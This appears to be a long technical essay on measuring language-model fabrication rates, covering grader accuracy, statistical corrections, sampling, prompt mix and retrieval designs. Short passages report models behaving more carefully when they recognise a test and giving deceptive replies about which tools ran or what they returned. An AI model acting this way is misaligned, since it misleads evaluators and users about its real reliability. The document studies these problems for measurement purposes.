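For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had eleven annotators, most of them specialists, label 660 summaries by ten models. The annotators could call a hallucination "unwanted", "benign" (absent from the article but true or reasonable) or "questionable" (open to dispute). On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.75 for the clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries, but 0.58 once "questionable" became a separate category. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

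The treatment of doubtful cases also changed the rates. GPT-4o hallucinated in 39% of the summaries if only unwanted hallucinations count, and in 66% if all three kinds do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were 49% and 84%, and it fell from fourth place to joint seventh under the wider definition, largely because it added many benign details. The summaries were deliberately difficult, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

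Long documents make labelling harder. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators to check answers against documents of up to 94,000 characters. Individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were correct 89% of the time. A single human label is therefore a weak standard for a task like this. Chen and colleagues collected up to six per sentence.

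Human annotators may also miss errors that a model finds. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators reviewed cases where models disagreed with the original human labels and usually sided with the models, especially when a model gave detailed reasons. Some of those reasons were probably right, but a detailed explanation can persuade someone of a wrong label. A fairer test would give adjudicators equally detailed reasons for both labels.

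### How accurate automated graders are

For a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts, sensitivity is the share of real fabrications it flags, and specificity is the share of sound items it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and tossing a coin would score 50%.

On FaithBench, the best of 12 detectors had a balanced accuracy of 58%. HHEM-2.1-Open, the open version of Vectara's leaderboard classifier, scored 51%. But Bao and colleagues had chosen the articles because popular detectors, including this one, disagreed about their summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same classifier scored between 64% and 77% on three other sets of summaries, which is still low for measuring rates of a few per cent.

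Tamber and colleagues improved model grading with FaithJudge, which shows the grader how people labelled other summaries of the same article. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader, it flagged 322 of FaithBench's 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). Without such examples, the best balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 69%. The method requires people to label several summaries of every article first. The 81% and 87% also leave out the benign and questionable cases.

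A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a grader flags too many hallucinations or too few. In *CrossHallu* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with a human expert on 91% of 180 answers, which is reassuring but doesn't by itself show how often it missed hallucinations or flagged them wrongly. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a grader of multi-step tasks found 92% of the hallucinations, and 80% of its flags were right, yet its kappa was only 0.46. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the items contained a hallucination and that the grader wrongly flagged about half of the rest. If it wrongly flagged items at that rate for a model that rarely hallucinated, most of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI reports 75% agreement between its grader and humans, which doesn't show whether the resulting hallucination rates are too high or too low.

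A grader can fail even when it is given the answers. Monperrus gave five models a list of known falsehoods about himself and asked which ones appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of the falsehoods present, and 99% of its reports were right. GPT-4o mini found 34%, and three-quarters of its reports were wrong. Graders usually have a harder task, because they have to recognise fabrications without a list.

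Testing a grader against a model's labels can hide such weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested a grader whose prompt included a few examples. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, was 0.93 against a model's labels and 0.69 against human labels. The model's labels apparently came from the same model as the grader, given the same instructions without the examples, so that test largely compared the grader with itself.

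### Natural and planted errors

To test a grader, researchers need texts they know contain errors. In their meta-study *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov group these texts by how the errors arose. Natural errors arise when a model does an ordinary task, and people find them afterwards. Semi-natural errors also come from a model, but under conditions that encourage them, such as when researchers withhold a document needed to answer a question. Synthetic, or planted, errors are introduced deliberately, when someone alters a correct text or instructs a model to write a false answer. Planting errors is easy and lets researchers control which types appear, but a detector may learn to recognise signs of planting instead of falsehood.

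Chen and colleagues trained a small model to detect hallucinations. It had an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two sets of natural errors. F1 fell partly because hallucinations were rarer in the natural sets, which by itself lowers the score. But sensitivity, which doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, also fell, from 99% to 70% and 77%.

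Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report in *PARALLAX* that four of the six benchmarks they examined put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt, which gives detectors a shortcut. On HaluEval, simply comparing wording scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. On RAGTruth, a set of naturally occurring errors, all 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Most of these methods look for signs of error in a model's internal activity or in differences between repeated answers. Chen and colleagues' results show that graders that compare an answer with its source document do better on RAGTruth, though they are far from perfect.

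Marín tested whether software that represents meaning as numbers would place a correct answer closer to the question than a false one. It did so for 88–97% of HaluEval pairs, depending on the software, but for only 69–78% of pairs when one person had invented the false answers from memory. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote false answers to the same 212 questions, the range was 73–76%, about the same as for the human writer. HaluEval's false answers therefore seem easy to detect because of how its designers built it, not because a machine wrote them.

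Some detectors trained on planted errors can find real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a model on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 authentic reviews in which people had found 20 hallucinations. The detector caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the material that contained no hallucinations. If each hallucination was in a different review, counting flags would give a hallucination rate of about 23%, when the true rate was 1.7%. Twenty cases is also a small sample. A detector that misses one error in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

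Belikova and Rykov conclude that a score describes a detector together with a benchmark, and that scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the definitions, units and metrics match. They illustrate this with data in which several people marked the exact words that were hallucinated. When one person's marking lay entirely inside the others' combined marking, the average score was 0.03 under a metric that requires identical boundaries, 0.50 under one based on overlap, and 1.00 under one that accepts any narrower marking. The last metric would also give 1.00 to a detector that marked only a single letter of each error.

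### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The observed rate mixes fabrications that the grader caught with sound items that it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model graders:

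true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of 1,000 answers. The corrected fabrication rate is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Of the 100 flagged answers, about 53 are real fabrications and 47 are false alarms. If the grader flags only 5%, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags.

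| Observed rate | Corrected: 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | Corrected: 81% sensitivity, 87% specificity (FaithJudge on FaithBench) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | below zero |
| 10% | 5.9% | below zero |
| 20% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 52.9% | 54.0% |

A result below zero means the observed rate is lower than the expected false-alarm rate. That can happen by chance, or because the grader raises fewer false alarms on the new material than it did when people tested it. FaithJudge's figures come from unusually hard summaries, so applying them to ordinary summaries would probably subtract too much.

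Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty. Leaving aside small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate r is

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + r² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)

Here p is the observed rate among n answers, a is the sensitivity measured on m₁ fabricated answers, and b is the specificity measured on m₀ sound ones. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

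Suppose the grader above flags 10% of 2,000 answers, and people have tested it on 100 fabricated and 200 sound answers. The corrected rate is 5.9%, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. If the grader's accuracy were known exactly, the margin would be 1.5 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the grader's specificity, so when fabrications are rare, most of the human labels should go to sound answers.

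The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the test as on the human-labelled set. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that this assumption failed when models graded the answers of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The formula divides by this number, so when it is small, a small error in the labels becomes a large error in the rate. In one comparison, a correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models ranked the better model as worse with high confidence. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes of its separate audit of 288 items that more labels don't remove the problem if they come from the wrong material.

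It is sometimes better to estimate a rate from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of labels to test a grader with using them to estimate the rate directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, none of seven model graders was accurate enough to beat direct estimation, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test. By the paper's formula, if the true fabrication rate is 5% and the labelled answers are a random sample, sensitivity and specificity must both reach about 96% for the grader to help.

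### Combining human and model labels

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to adjust the model's result without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The grader labels a large sample, and people and the grader both label a small random sample from the same source. In its simplest form,

estimated rate = grader's rate on the large sample + (human rate − grader's rate on the small sample)

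Suppose the grader flags 10% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 500, it flags 55 (11%), while people find 34 fabrications (6.8%). The grader's rate is 4.2 points too high there, so the corrected estimate of the fabrication rate is 10% − 4.2%, or 5.8%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the grader is wrong. If it made 25 false alarms and missed four fabrications in the small sample, the estimate has a margin of about 2.2 points, no better than the 500 human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when it is unreliable:

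estimated rate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on the large sample − grader's rate on the small sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. The best value here is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 6.3% with a margin of 1.7 points. People would have to label about 870 answers to match that precision without a grader.

The small labelled sample must represent the answers whose fabrication rate the researcher wants to estimate. Lee and colleagues show that the simple version becomes biased if fabrications are more common in the labelled sample than in the large one. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works in that case, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both samples. Fiedler found PPI++ more stable with weak graders, but it needs human labels for every model being compared.

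### Sampling error

Even a perfect grader sees only a sample. For n independent answers and a measured rate p, the approximate 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

If a model fabricates on 17% of 200 independent questions, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 22%. If a second model fabricates on 12% of another 200 questions, the 5-point difference between the models has a margin of about 7 points and could be due to chance. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions.

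This formula fails when the sample contains no fabrications, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. With no fabrications in 300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000, the figure at issue in a Texas case against a health-software company, would require about 300,000 checked answers with no fabrications.

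If the grader catches only 90% of fabrications, the number of answers needed rises to about 333,000. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, it would wrongly flag more than 300 of them, and people would have to review each flagged answer. The approximation 3/n doesn't work for a single answer. The exact upper limit is then 95%, which is all that one clean biography in Monperrus's test can establish about a model's rate.

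These formulas need independent observations, but errors cluster within answers, as they did in ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people. Claims that rest on the same search results can also fail together. Statisticians measure this clustering with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if claims in the same answer are no more alike than other claims and 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. With m claims in each answer,

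effective number of claims = actual number / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose a test checks 1,000 claims, ten from each of 100 answers, and finds 10% fabricated. If the claims were independent, the 95% margin of error would be ±1.9 points. If claims in the same answer have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the sample is only as precise as 270 independent claims, and the margin is ±3.6 points. Asking the same question eight times also produces correlated results, which widen the margin in the same way.

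Resampling can handle this without an estimate of ρ. A computer draws whole answers at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to estimate how often reviewers' comments matched. It resampled whole papers instead of individual comments, and also varied the grader's sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 rounds, so that one interval covered uncertainty from both the sample and the grader's accuracy.

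### The mix of prompts

A large sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong prompts. Suppose a model fabricates in 2% of answers to ordinary requests, which make up nine-tenths of production traffic (the real conversations that users have with a product), and in 30% of answers to the rest. Its rate in use is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the same model's rate is 16%. Both figures are correct, but only the first describes what users encounter.

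Hallucination rates differ just as much between actual question sets. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* found rates of 30.3% on TriviaQA, 30.6% on TruthfulQA and 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. A test with 80% of its questions from HotpotQA and the rest split evenly between the other two would give a rate of 64%, while one with 10% from HotpotQA would give 35%. The study warns against reading its rates as estimates of how common hallucinations are.

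A test can still oversample difficult prompts, as long as the researcher knows what share of real traffic each type makes up and reweights the results to match. With 200 ordinary and 200 difficult prompts in the example above, the reweighted rate would be 4.8% with a margin of about 1.9 points. Reweighting can't supply a rate for a type of prompt that the test left out. It also assumes that the test's difficult prompts resemble the ones users send, which is doubtful if the researcher selected them because models had failed on them.

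### Contamination and models that recognise a test

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. In a closed-book test, the model can then repeat an answer it would not otherwise know, which lowers the measured fabrication rate without improving performance on other questions. In a grounded test, contamination can raise the rate, because a model that remembers other coverage of a news story may add true details that the supplied article doesn't contain.

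A model may score well on a test because its training data included the questions. The usual check is to compare results on public and private questions, as Artificial Analysis did for AA-Omniscience. Generating new documents for each test, as RIKER can, reduces the risk. Graders need the same check. Tamber and colleagues note that Vectara trained HHEM-2.1-Open partly on RAGTruth's training examples, so the grader's score on other RAGTruth examples may overstate its accuracy on unfamiliar material.

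Even when the questions are new, a model can recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully. Suppose a model fabricates in 5% of ordinary answers but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of the test prompts, the measured rate is 4.5%, and if it recognises 80%, the measured rate is 1%. In its coding simulation, OpenAI excluded cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, but this doesn't remove cases in which the model recognises a test without saying so. A stronger check is to compare the fabrication rate on real users' unaltered prompts with the rate on test prompts of the same type and difficulty. A higher rate on the real prompts would suggest that the model is more careful when tested, though it could also mean that the two sets were badly matched.

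### A measurement protocol

1. Before collecting any answers, define a fabrication and choose the denominator. Decide how to count garbled references, unverifiable claims, hedged statements and abstentions.
2. Draw prompts at random from production traffic and sort them by type. Record each type's share, then add extra prompts of rare or risky types if necessary.
3. Set the sample size from the precision required. For a rate near 5%, a margin of one point takes about 1,800 independent answers. For a claim of almost no fabrications, use the 3/n rule.
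4. Run the product as users receive it, with the same model version, instructions, search tools and settings. Save every reply, including refusals and empty ones.
5. Have at least two people independently label a random sample of answers of each type, with the relevant sources available and the model's name hidden. Record their agreement before they discuss anything, and have a third person settle the remaining disputes.
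6. Run the automated grader on all the answers. Measure its sensitivity and specificity against the human labels, separately for each model and, if the numbers allow, each type of prompt. Planted errors can help with debugging the grader but shouldn't supply these figures.
7. Use prediction-powered inference if the human-labelled answers are a random sample of the same material. Use the Rogan-Gladen correction if they come from elsewhere and there is good evidence that the grader's error rates carry over. If the grader is too weak for either, rely on the human labels.
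8. Multiply the corrected rate for each type of prompt by that type's share of traffic, and add the results.
9. Calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole answers, or whole conversations if they have several turns. Resample the human-labelled answers as well, and repeat the correction each time.
10. Repeat the measurement with new private prompts, and again whenever the model, its instructions or its search tools change. Keep the old grader for at least one round, so that a change of grader doesn't look like a change in the model.

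## Experiments that separate retrieval from generation

When a product with a search tool gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the right document, or the model may have misreported a document it had. A single fabrication rate counts both errors together. Researchers can separate them by limiting how much of the answer the model writes, or by recording which passages the model had when it wrote the answer.

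### Five designs

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a question that shows how the designs differ: when did the organisation that published *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* close down? According to the accompanying passages, the British Railways Board published the booklet in 1991 and operated from 1963 to 2001, so the answer is 2001.

A model that works from memory alone sees only the question. It can invent the publisher, the year and a source for both.

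A model that decides when to search can still do all of that, because it may skip the search or look for the wrong thing. It can also misdescribe the search. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), when OpenAI monitors ChatGPT conversations for deception, it counts replies that lie about which tools the model ran or what they returned.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches every time and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. The model can't skip the search, but because it writes freely, it can ignore the passages, add details from memory or credit a passage with something it doesn't contain.

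In a copy-only system, the model replies only with positions, such as "passage 2, first sentence", and software copies the text from the stored document. None of the model's own words reach the reader, so it can't change a date or invent a source. It can still select a misleading sentence. For example, the railway passages include the genuine sentence "Until 1997 it was responsible for most railway services in Great Britain", which suggests the wrong year. The model can also fabricate if it is allowed to add headings or linking sentences of its own.

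A plain search engine returns documents and writes nothing. The reader has to find the Board's dates and connect them to the booklet.

| Design | What the model writes | Fabrications still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | Everything | Invented facts and sources |
| Model decides when to search | Everything, including search queries | The same, plus false accounts of the search |
| Retrieval, then free writing | The answer | Unsupported additions and misreported passages |
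| Copy-only | Positions of passages | Only those already in the documents, though a passage may mislead |
| Search engine | Nothing | Only those already in the documents |

### Splitting the rate in two

Joren and colleagues call a set of passages sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer, whether or not the passages are true. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for determining which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali's train journey from Paris to Marseille makes the set sufficient.

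With this definition, the rate has two parts:

fabrication rate = c × f + (1 − c) × g

Here c is the chance that retrieval found enough to answer the question, f is the fabrication rate when it did, and g is the fabrication rate when it didn't. The formula resembles the earlier one for trap questions, but g also covers questions whose answer is in a document the search missed.

Joren and colleagues had people label the passages for 115 difficult questions, and 63 of the sets (54.8%) were sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly 14.3% of the time with sufficient passages and 40.4% of the time with insufficient ones. Its overall rate was therefore

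0.548 × 14.3% + 0.452 × 40.4% = 7.8% + 18.3% = 26.1%

The table gives the same calculation for all five models. The last column shows what each model's rate of wrong answers would be if retrieval found enough information to answer 90% of questions and the models behaved as before. All the rates include ordinary mistakes as well as fabrications.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Overall | Overall if c were 90% |
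|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 26.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 18.3% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 26.3% |

Better retrieval would help Claude a great deal and GPT-4o hardly at all. GPT-4o had the lowest overall rate on these questions, but Claude's would be lower if retrieval found enough information for more than about 69% of them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, halving the errors on insufficient passages would lower the overall rate to 17.0%, about the same effect as raising c from 55% to 90%. The method of calculation is more useful than the ranking because these models are old and the groups are small. Claude's 3.2% is two answers out of 63, and the margin of error on its 36.5% is about 13 points.

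The result also depends on what counts as a fabrication. GPT-4o correctly answered 23.1% of the questions that had insufficient passages. If a product presents these answers as coming from the passages, they are unsupported even though they are true. Counting them as fabrications would raise GPT-4o's overall rate from 13.9% to as much as 24.3%.

### When passages discourage abstention

Poor passages can lead a model to make more errors than it would with no passages. In one of the study's comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages, and so made no errors, but it abstained on only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident.

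However, many of the lost abstentions became correct answers. On Musique, where each question requires two to four linked facts, the small model Mistral 7B went from 6.6% correct to 28.8% when it received passages. Its abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, and its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Passages seem most likely to add errors when a model would otherwise have abstained on nearly everything. The wording of the task may also have contributed, because the main instruction told models to answer from the search results and end with "The answer is:", without offering "I don't know" as an option.

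Making the system abstain whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many good answers, because the leading models were right on 35–62% of such questions in the study's larger question sets. Sometimes the models remembered the answer, sometimes the passages filled a gap in what they knew, and sometimes they had an even chance on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence, and withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%. After Mistral was trained on examples that included "I don't know", its wrong answers on Musique rose to about 75%.

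*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which several agents break up a complex query and search repeatedly for sufficient context before the system writes an answer. This should raise c, but even with perfect retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have answered 14.3% of Joren and colleagues' questions incorrectly, so the writing step needs to be tested separately.

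### GPT-5 with and without browsing

OpenAI ran the same prompts with browsing on and off, so its results are some of the clearest evidence on what search changes. For GPT-5, it used LongFact's prompts about concepts and objects and FActScore's biography prompts. The model o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them online in groups of ten. OpenAI's charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, report hallucinations as a share of claims. Each cell gives the rate without browsing, then with it.

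| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed roughly three-quarters of the errors made by gpt-5-thinking and o3. On concepts, it removed only about a third of gpt-5-thinking's errors and a quarter of o3's, and o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing than without. This fits the theory that models fabricate mainly about arbitrary facts, since a biography consists largely of dates, places and employers, while many texts explain the same broad concept.

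The choice of model mattered as much as the search tool. On all three sets of prompts, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without web access than o3 made with it. Even with access to documents, o3 evidently still made claims they didn't support, or answered without consulting them.

The charts can't show which of these happened. "Browsing enabled" means that the model could search, and the rates combine answers where it searched with answers where it didn't. The charts also don't show c, f or g. The grader may slightly favour browsing too, because if a model copies an error from a popular web page and the grader finds the same page, the claim passes.

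### GPT-5.2 on ChatGPT-style prompts

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 with and without browsing, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The rates without browsing appear in techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, and the rates with browsing appear in a summary by the writer Marina Lyubimova. Both sources give 5.8% for GPT-5.2 with browsing, which Lyubimova identifies as the share of answers with at least one major error. The rates without browsing are presumably shares of answers too.

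| Model | Browsing off | Browsing on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% | 47% |

GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 from memory but worse with browsing, so a buyer comparing the two would need the rate for the setting they intend to use. GPT-5.2's rate per claim with browsing was 0.8%. OpenAI also reports a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. That must be a rate per claim to be consistent with the 5.8% of answers that contained a major error.

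These figures describe favourable conditions, because OpenAI set reasoning effort to the maximum, according to its GPT-5.2 announcement. They also aren't comparable with the earlier series. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* put gpt-5-thinking at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers with a major error. The December figures for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%. The rate per claim fell by three-quarters while the rate per answer rose by half, so the prompts, the grader or the settings must have changed.

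OpenAI tested what happens when retrieval fails completely by giving models a browsing tool that returns only errors. GPT-5.2 Thinking gave deceptive replies 9.1% of the time and GPT-5.1 Thinking 9.4%, according to the same card. A model that sees an error message can at least tell that it has found nothing. It gets no such warning from a page that covers the right subject but lacks the answer, and this may be the more dangerous failure. Comparing OpenAI's rates with those of Joren and colleagues can't settle which failure is worse, because the models, questions and definitions of failure all differ.

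### Search and memory in FACTS

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests memory and search separately. The memory part has 2,104 questions that reflect what users ask about, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The search part has 1,884 questions that usually require several steps. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so differences between models come from how they word their queries and use the results.

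The next table shows wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all questions. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and abstentions.

| Model | Memory: wrong | Memory: abstained | Search: wrong | Search: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.2% | 1.4% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.0% | 13.3% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 55.5% | 14.0% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
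| GPT-5 mini | 16.4% | 67.6% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.9% | 14.4% | 11.8% | 20.9% |

The two parts use different questions and filter them differently, so the drop from memory to search doesn't measure the benefit of searching. The memory part keeps only questions that five models with public weights all got wrong, while the search part keeps only questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't answer without searching.

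The five models differed much more on the memory questions, where they got 16% to 70% wrong, than on the search questions, where they got 10% to 13% wrong. A poor memory seems to matter much less once a model can look things up. Jackson and colleagues had suggested that models that have little knowledge but can detect when they lack an answer would work well with tools, and GPT-5 mini fits that description. But Grok 4 Fast, which guessed freely from memory, did almost as well with search.

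FACTS also gives little sign that search generally makes models abstain less often. Of the 15 models, seven abstained more often on the search questions than on the memory questions, and eight less often.

Cheng and colleagues compared search and memory on the same questions for one subset. They replaced the main name in simple questions with a description, so "the birthplace of John Lennon" became "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models of the time answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. A search tool adds little if the model can't work out what to search for, though newer models are much better at this.

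### Citations and copied text

Making a model cite its sources is a compromise between free writing and copying. Models cite badly without internet access. Akari Asai, a researcher quoted by Human Progress, found that an offline GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong, though it fabricated or muddled half as many as GPT-4o.

In citation-bound generation, the model writes its own sentences but must attach the number of a supplied passage to each one. Software can reject any number that doesn't match a passage, so an invented source never reaches the reader, but it can't check whether the passage supports the sentence. *HalluHard* found this gap in 2026 when it tested GPT-5.2 with a search tool. The model gave far fewer faulty references on research questions, but it misreported genuine sources about as often as it did without the tool.

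Measuring citation support therefore takes two rates:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation coverage = claims with a supporting citation / all claims

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, 18 of which have one citation each, and 15 of those citations support their claims. Precision is 15/18, or 83%, and coverage is 15/20, or 75%. If the model cited sources for only the five claims that were easiest to support, and all five citations were correct, precision would rise to 100% while coverage fell to 25%. A provider that publishes only precision could therefore raise its score by leaving harder claims uncited.

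Copying removes one source of error that remains with citation, because the answer uses the document's exact words. A string match can confirm that a quotation appears character for character in the stored text. The check needs no grader and takes very little compute, so a provider can run it on every quotation instead of a sample. In a copy-only system, any mismatch is a software fault. If the model retypes quotations, the share that don't match is the rate of altered or invented quotations.

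String matching suits quotations, which should reproduce the exact wording, but it is a poor way to mark free answers. Joren and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer, "August 13, 1896", fails a string match because the reference answer is "13 August 1896". Another model, asked about Amazon's most-watched premiere, described the plot of *The Rings of Power* without answering the question, but passed because its reply contained the title. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had passages sufficient to answer the question on Musique, 60.1% of its answers contained the reference wording, but a model grader judged 83.4% correct.

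A perfect match doesn't establish relevance either. Joren and colleagues found that 13% of passages containing the correct answer's exact words were still insufficient to answer the question. For example, a passage can contain the correct name but no information relevant to the question.

Copied text can lose its context in the same way. If a document says "there is no evidence that the drug is effective", copying only the last four words reverses the meaning but still passes a string match. Copying whole sentences along with the sentences around them reduces the risk, though a qualification may still be pages away. Linking to the exact place in the document helps more, provided the reader follows the link.

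Accurate copying also doesn't make a source true. A system that quoted the April Fool's story about computers powered by bees would pass every string match, and so would one that copied an invented reference from a published conference paper. As models write more of the web, some retrieved pages will have real addresses and dates but contain fabrications that another model produced earlier.

### Scoring retrieval and writing apart

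A system that keeps retrieval and writing apart can log the query, the documents returned, the passages chosen and the final text. It has to save the documents as they were when retrieved, or an evaluator might later blame the model for a mismatch caused by an edit to a web page. With these records, an evaluator can give two models the same passages to compare their writing, or give one model the results of two search engines to compare retrieval.

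Scoring retrieval and generation separately can show that a model has become worse even when the overall fabrication rate has improved. Suppose a product's retrieval finds enough information for 80% of questions in January, and the model fabricates in 2% of answers when it has enough and 20% when it doesn't. The overall rate is 5.6%. In February, a better search engine raises the share of questions with enough information to 90%, but a new model fabricates in 3% of answers when it has enough and still 20% when it doesn't. The overall rate falls to 4.7%, so anyone looking only at that number would conclude that the new model was an improvement.

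To apply the formula to real traffic, an evaluator has to judge whether the passages for each question were sufficient. Users' questions don't come with reference answers, but a model can make this judgment without one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 93% of Joren and colleagues' 115 questions.

Even at that accuracy, labelling errors distort the results somewhat. About 6.5% of the passages that Gemini labelled sufficient were not. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved on those as it did on other insufficient passages, its measured error rate with sufficient passages would be about 5.4% instead of 3.2%. The evaluation would then count some retrieval failures as generation failures. A sample of human labels can correct this, as with any other grader.

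### What the restrictions cost

The designs that allow the least fabrication also answer fewer questions. One FACTS question asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years. Presumably no document states that sum, so a copy-only system could at best return three passages and leave the arithmetic to the reader. In Joren and colleagues' test, 24% of the sufficient passages didn't contain the answer's exact words. Some of these mismatches were probably due to spelling or date format, but others would have required an inference that a system can't express by copying.

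The same limit applies when a reader needs synthesis, such as an account of how the evidence on a treatment has changed over ten years, because a list of accurate extracts doesn't weigh the studies. Copied passages also read badly together because they repeat background and use terms defined earlier in their sources. They may be in the wrong language too, and translating them would require the model to write freely again. Some products may therefore work best if the model writes the explanation and software inserts the figures, quotations and references that a reader is most likely to rely on.

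Models in the search part of FACTS averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. More searching didn't guarantee better answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with an average of 3.4 searches, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and scored well below it.

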